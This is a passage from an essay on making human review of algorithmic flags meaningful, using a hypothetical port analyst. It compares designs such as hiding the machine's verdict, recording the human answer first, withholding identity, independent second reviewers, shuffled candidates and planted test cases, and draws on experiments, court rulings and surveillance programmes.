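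The European ruling on air passengers illustrates the second part of his argument. The judges knew that the screening produced a fairly substantial number of false positives. They still accepted it as a suitable way to fight terrorism and serious crime, but wrote that its suitability essentially depended on the human check working properly. If the check doesn't work, much of the legal case for screening everyone fails. The court set conditions for the check but did not test whether reviewers could meet them.

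The first part of the argument seems too broad, since Germany's passenger reviewers could correct the software's mistakes about identity. Green's claim is much stronger for flags based on suspicion, which a reviewer can't settle by checking a passport number. If a law requires the same "human review" for both kinds of flag, the review will be a useful check on identity matches but may be only a formality for flags based on suspicion.

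One reply to Green is that lawmakers can write duties that an inspector can check. At present they tend to regulate the reviewer's training and authority instead. Washington's face recognition law, for example, defines meaningful human review as review by trained people with the authority to change the decision. The port's analyst could meet that definition while forwarding all 400 names.

A testable duty might instead require reviewers to clear at least 80 percent of innocent people. An inspector could slip 50 files on drivers known to be innocent into the analyst's normal work and count how many she clears. An analyst who clears people by tossing a coin would have less than one chance in 10,000 of clearing 40 or more. The inspector would also have to include files on known smugglers, because an analyst could otherwise pass by clearing everybody.

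Such a test only works if the analyst can't recognize the planted files and can investigate them as she would real ones. This is easy to arrange with two photographs of a face but difficult with an invented flower seller, because someone has to play the wholesaler when the analyst calls. The test would also not show whether the system had picked people for a discriminatory reason, so it could not have answered the objection to SyRI.

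Green's proposal overlaps with this reply. He would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public or its representatives would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the system. Under most of the existing rules, if the analyst's review fails, Penhallow has to discover that the system flagged her and then bring a complaint or a lawsuit, whereas Green would require the port to show that its analyst could do the job before it started using the system.

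Democratic approval isn't a reliable safeguard on its own. SyRI had a basis in Dutch legislation, and elected legislatures in Hesse and Hamburg had authorised the police analysis there. In all three cases, a court later ruled that the legislature had approved too much.

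## Designs between a bare name and a full assessment

A port can give its analyst more than Ruth Penhallow's name without giving a verdict on her. At least six designs fall between a bare name and a verdict. Some change what the analyst sees or when, and others change who checks the analyst's work.

| Design | How it works | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict | The system shows the records that matter but no conclusion | Mostly volunteers |
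| Human first | The analyst records her own view before she sees the score | Volunteers and some professionals |
| Identity last | The analyst sees the records and learns the name only if somebody approves | Apparently nobody, in a published experiment |
| Separate reviewers | Two people decide without seeing each other's answers | Fingerprint examiners |
| Shuffled candidates | Possible matches appear in random order, without scores | Fingerprint examiners, who didn't know about the shuffling |
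| Planted test cases | Managers mix files with known answers into the real ones | Airport baggage screeners |

### Evidence without a verdict

In this design, the system picks out a few records for the analyst to read. For Penhallow, it might show the nine crossings after midnight and the two crossings close to a van that police later seized. This gives the analyst specific records to check, which a bare name doesn't. But if she sees three records out of several hundred, she has to guess at the rest, so her judgment depends heavily on which ones the system chooses.

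Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model this choice. An algorithm knows every fact about a case but can show a person only a few, and the person estimates the others. A naive reader takes the facts at face value. A sophisticated reader also asks why the algorithm picked them:

Naive belief = P(whole case | the facts shown)

Sophisticated belief = P(whole case | the facts shown, and the algorithm's choice to show them)

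One of their examples, adapted to the port, shows why this matters. Suppose the only relevant facts about a driver are whether she travels alone (1 for yes, 0 for no) and her number of night crossings (either 0 or 9). All four combinations are equally common, and the system can show only one fact. It shows whether she travels alone if the sum of the two numbers is odd, and her number of night crossings if the sum is even.

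Penhallow travels alone and has nine night crossings, so the total is ten and the screen shows the nine crossings. An analyst who knows the rule can work out that Penhallow travels alone, and can recover the hidden fact for every other driver too, but a naive analyst can't. When the screen shows only that a driver travels alone, the naive analyst guesses 4.5 night crossings and is always wrong by 4.5. Her average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the system always showed the night crossings.

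The best algorithm for sophisticated readers therefore uses its choice of facts as a code, which naive readers miss. Guo and Spiess also prove that finding the best code is NP-hard even when the system shows only one fact, meaning that no known method can do it quickly for large problems. They recommend designing for naive readers, for whom a computer can try each small set of facts and keep the one that leaves the reader with the smallest error. If the facts are answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions, the best rule is to show the most surprising ones.

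Under that rule, the designer would show a surprising fact in Penhallow's favour as readily as one against her, because the model assumes that the designer wants the reader to see the whole case accurately. If a vendor instead displayed only the facts that raised her score, a naive analyst would mistake nine night crossings for a fair sample of her travel.

Guo and Spiess tested their algorithms on data about 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, with a simulated naive reader who had to estimate each home's value and other features. The reader's error was 1.00 with no facts, 0.39 with the same ten facts for every home, and 0.16 with ten facts chosen separately for each home. With all 43 facts it rose to 0.24, because the reader's simple statistical model misused some of them. However, the algorithm had access to each home's owner-reported value when choosing what to show, while the port's system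 has no equivalent information about whether Penhallow is a smuggler.

Real readers can misuse facts, and then the most informative fact may do harm. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, give the example of a doctor who has three possible tests and gives far too much weight to the first, which is the most informative. Her error is 0.14 with no tests, 0.25 with all three and 0.09 if the algorithm leaves out the first. If she can learn a test's true importance by using it once, showing her all three from the start gives a lower total error by the third patient. An analyst who overreacts to night crossings might also do better without seeing them, but she has little chance of learning, because investigators rarely tell analysts how their cases ended.

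Hiding a fact because the analyst can't be trusted with it also comes close to manipulating her. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which gives her more control. The software rules out unlikely explanations but doesn't recommend any of the others. The person chooses an explanation and asks for the evidence for and against it. In his medical example, the software narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. The lesion's colour and bleeding are evidence for one type of cancer, while its itchiness and asymmetric shape are evidence against it.

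Suppose Penhallow's records also include forty uneventful daytime trips last year. The analyst would work through her case like this.

1. The screen shows three explanations the system can't rule out: Penhallow smuggles for money, a gang is forcing her, or she has a lawful job at night.
2. The analyst picks smuggling for money. The night crossings and the seized van count in favour, and the daytime trips count against.
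3. She picks the lawful job. The crossings fall on the same weekdays, which counts in favour, but the system has no record of an employer.
4. She now has a specific question, so she finds out whom Penhallow works for and calls the flower wholesaler.

The analyst has not seen the score of 0.91 or read that Penhallow is "probably a driver, not an organiser". But the list of explanations includes a lawful job only because somebody put it there. If the software can list only kinds of smuggler, she has to think of a lawful explanation herself.

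Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate how strongly each record counts for or against an explanation:

Weight = log [ P(record | explanation is true) ÷ P(record | explanation is false) ]

With invented figures for Penhallow and logarithms to base 10, the weights for smuggling might be:

| Record | Smugglers who have it | Innocent drivers who have it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
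| Nine crossings after midnight | 60% | 3% | +1.3 |
| Two crossings close to a seized van | 10% | 0.5% | +1.3 |
| Forty uneventful daytime trips | 10% | 20% | −0.3 |

The weights add up to 2.3, so the three records together are 200 times as common among smugglers. With a base rate of one in a thousand, her chance of being a smuggler is about 17 percent. Adding the weights is correct only if the records are unrelated. If the seized van also crossed at night, any night driver was more likely to be near it, so the total counts Penhallow's working hours twice.

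Le and colleagues tested the method on 302 online volunteers, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the houses.

| What the volunteers saw | Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | Rejected the model's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% |
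| The evidence behind the model's answer, but not the answer | 54% | 41% |

Showing evidence on every price made people much less likely to repeat the model's mistakes, but also made them reject more of its correct answers. If the changes were the same size at the port, where 340 of the 400 flagged drivers are innocent, the analyst would pass on about 70 fewer innocent drivers and wrongly clear about four more smugglers. The design suits flags that are mostly wrong, because with a model that is right more than about 76 percent of the time, the same changes would increase the total number of mistakes.

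The people who saw evidence without knowing which price it supported often ignored it and relied on their own ideas about houses. People could likewise ignore Penhallow's records if a system highlights them without explaining what they are meant to show. Evidence can also mislead people, as it did for one house where all the evidence pointed to a medium price and everybody chose it, but the house belonged in the high group.

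A second experiment was less encouraging. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 German volunteers to estimate whether four people earned more than the median income. Those who could open evidence for and against took about 10 seconds longer per person than those who had no AI, and their estimates were no better. On average, their estimates were the worst of the five groups, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Only 63 percent opened the evidence in every round. They also mentioned fewer than two personal characteristics when they explained their decisions, compared with about three for people without AI, so the evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking.

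Volunteers pricing houses or guessing incomes may behave differently from professionals judging a real case. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online volunteers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the volunteers 76 percent, so expertise helped, but not much. On those questions, both groups did better without AI than with its wrong suggestion, whether that came as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text.

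Intelligence agencies have long taught a similar method, done by hand, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst rates each piece of evidence against each explanation. In an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, researchers had some of them use the method on an invented case, and those analysts were no more accurate than the others. The experiment didn't involve AI, but it tested people in the relevant profession, and it is a reason not to assume that laying out evidence neatly will improve judgment.

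### Human first

The analyst can also give her own answer before she sees the machine's. She gets Penhallow's name and records, estimates a 10 percent chance of smuggling and writes that the crossings fall on regular weekdays. The system saves her answer and only then shows her its score of 0.91. She may revise her estimate, but both versions stay on file.

This is meant to keep the score from becoming her starting point. It also lets a supervisor at the port see how often she changed her answer after seeing the score and, where the outcome is known, whether the change was for the better. Her first answer still can't be fully independent, because she already knows that the system flagged Penhallow.

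Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Other versions make people wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), these methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But Kornowicz notes that in a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and others, compared with ordinary explanations, forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't improve performance.

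Another drawback is that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). An analyst with 400 names could easily get around the requirement by typing "unsure" every time. The effect also depends on the task and the person. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing methods failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who don't enjoy thinking hard.

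Tests on professionals give little support for the design. Riccardo Fogliato and others had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Le and colleagues cite this work as a sign that experts who answer first make too little use of good advice. In the loan experiment, committing to an estimate first made no consistent difference. Ignoring the machine would do less harm at the port than in radiology, since most of the port system's flags are wrong. But nobody has tried the design on people who review flags.

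The port also has to decide what to show the analyst after she has answered. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) found that volunteers made more accurate decisions when they saw how uncertain an AI was than when they saw only its prediction. This is a reason to show her the score rather than a second bare "yes". However, the researchers checked the quality of the uncertainty figures against the correct answers before showing them to anyone, and a port rarely has those answers.

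### Identity last

A designer can also do the opposite of identifier-only output and give the analyst the reasons without the name. Prüm's fingerprint exchange already works this way, but its examiners need only two prints. The procedure for Penhallow would be as follows.

1. The screen shows "Driver 4417", with eleven crossings in six weeks, nine of them after midnight, and two close to a van that police later seized. It shows no name, address or number plate.
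2. The analyst asks questions that don't reveal who the driver is. She learns that Driver 4417 has no customs convictions and usually crosses on the same weekdays.
3. She writes down why she suspects smuggling and what she would check if she had the name.
4. Somebody outside her unit, perhaps a judge, decides whether her reasons are good enough.
5. If so, the system releases Penhallow's name and logs the release. The analyst can then call the wholesaler. If not, nobody at the port learns whom the system flagged.

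The design protects against officials browsing the records of people they know. It also stops an analyst from treating Penhallow differently because of her name, which would have hindered the Dutch officials who investigated every applicant of Ghanaian nationality. And it requires somebody to give a reason before anyone investigates a named person.

This design's main drawback is that the analyst can't find the facts most likely to clear Penhallow without knowing who she is. A judge who demands strong evidence will refuse to release most names, including those of most smugglers, while one who approves every plausible request provides little protection. The records may also reveal who she is. A colleague who works the night shift might well recognise a driver from those crossing times, and the more detail the analyst gets, the easier that becomes.

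American agencies planned two large systems of this kind. Total Information Awareness, the programme that helped inspire *Person of Interest*, began in 2002 at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its designers wanted to search huge collections of commercial and government records for signs of terrorist plots. They proposed a safeguard called selective revelation, under which an analyst would first see only general or anonymous results and need further authority to see anything more specific. A separate device between the analyst and the databases would enforce the limits and log her searches.

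Congress cut off the programme's funding in 2003 after an outcry over privacy, before anyone could find out whether the safeguard worked. Nolan told TIME that the cut only drove data mining into more secretive parts of government. He had drawn on *The Watchers*, a book by the journalist Shane Harris, who has reported that several of the programme's tools moved to the NSA without the privacy research.

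In the late 1990s, a small NSA team that included the mathematician William Binney built a system called ThinThread. It analysed communications but encrypted the identities of Americans, so that analysts could study a pattern of calls without knowing who was making them. They would decrypt a name only if the pattern gave them legal grounds. The NSA chose a larger and more expensive project instead. Binney has said that the agency later used part of ThinThread on Americans' records with the encryption removed. Much of what the public knows about the system comes from the people who built it, so claims about how well it worked need some caution.

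If Harris and Binney are right, in both cases the agency kept the ability to search and dropped the part that hid people's names. The search worked without that part, so nothing technical forced the agency to keep hiding names. A port that wanted a lasting safeguard would have to give the decryption keys to somebody it didn't control.

### Separate reviewers

Two analysts can review Penhallow's file without seeing each other's answers. This protects against one person's carelessness or bias. EU law will require it for some face matches, but a port could use it for any kind of flag.

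A design with more than one analyst would need a rule for disagreements. Suppose each analyst keeps 80 percent of the smugglers and clears 80 percent of the innocent drivers, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule for the 400 flagged drivers | Smugglers passed on | Innocent drivers passed on | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst decides | 48 | 68 | 41% |
| Both must agree to pass a driver on | 38 | 14 | 74% |
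| Either can pass a driver on | 58 | 122 | 32% |
| A third analyst settles disagreements | 54 | 35 | 60% |

If either analyst can pass a driver on, adding a second review means more innocent people are passed on, as happened in London when officers stopped anyone they disagreed about. Adding a third analyst gives the best balance, but the port would need 928 reviews a month instead of 400. If it had time for only 80 reviews, it could check 80 drivers once or 40 drivers twice.

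The best evidence for separate review comes from fingerprint examiners. In a 2011 study by Bradford Ulery and others, 169 examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1 percent of the comparisons where there was none, and missed 7.5 percent of the true matches. A second examiner working separately would have caught all the false matches and most of the missed ones. The examiners knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful than usual.

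A second review is a much weaker check when the reviewer knows the first answer. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. The examiners who verified the match knew a colleague had already made it, and they agreed. Spanish police later matched the print to another man.

Penhallow's case is harder than a fingerprint comparison because both analysts could study her file separately and still not find out about the flowers. The table's figures for two or three reviewers are therefore best cases. The port could make it less likely that both analysts make the same mistake by giving the second a different task, such as looking only for innocent explanations.

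### Shuffled candidates

When a fingerprint or face search returns twenty possible matches, the software can list them in random order and leave out the scores. The examiner then has no reason to pay more attention to the first candidate than the last. Dror and Wertheim found that examiners who hurried missed matches lower down the list. Shuffling addresses this problem, though their experiment did not test lists that examiners knew to be shuffled.

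Shuffling the candidates makes the review slower. An examiner who spends two minutes on each candidate needs 40 minutes for a list of twenty, even if the software would have ranked the right one first. Shuffling also wouldn't have helped Robert Williams, because he would have resembled the Detroit watch thief wherever he appeared on the list.

The method suits a list on which at most one candidate can be right, but it would work badly for the port's list of 400 drivers. If the analyst has time to check only 80 and picks them at random, she can expect to find 12 smugglers. In the earlier example where the scores were informative, the 50 highest-scoring drivers included 30. The port could get most of both benefits if the software selected the 80 highest-scoring drivers and shuffled their files. The analyst would then spend her time on the drivers most likely to be smugglers, without knowing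 which of them scored highest.

### Planted test cases

None of these designs shows whether the port's analysts are making good decisions. To find out, the port can regularly plant files with known answers. Airports do this with software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. Screeners also see threats more often because of the test images, which may help them spot real ones.

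The port should also record the override rate, which is the share of flags that analysts reject. By itself this figure can't show whether they rejected the right ones, as the European passenger data demonstrated. Together with the test results, it can reveal much more. Suppose an analyst keeps 80 percent of the planted smugglers, wrongly passes on 20 percent of the planted innocent drivers, and passes on 116 of the 400 real drivers. If s is the number of real smugglers among them, then:

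116 = 0.8 × s + 0.2 × (400 − s)

This gives s = 60, so the port estimates that 15 percent of its flags are right. It can make this estimate without knowing the truth about any of the 400 drivers.

But if the analyst really passes on 25 percent of innocent drivers rather than 20, the estimate falls from 60 smugglers to 29. A test with 50 innocent files can't reliably tell those two rates apart, so the port would need several hundred. The test files must also be as difficult as the real ones. The port could reuse old cases in which officers searched a van and recorded what they found, but the officers searched those vans because the drivers looked suspicious, so the cases aren't typical.

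Outsiders could judge whether the human review is real if the port published the error rates along with the override rate. If managers or politicians decide that a healthy override rate is 30 percent, an analyst can reach it by clearing every third driver without opening the file. But she would then also clear about a third of the planted smugglers, which would show up in the error rates.
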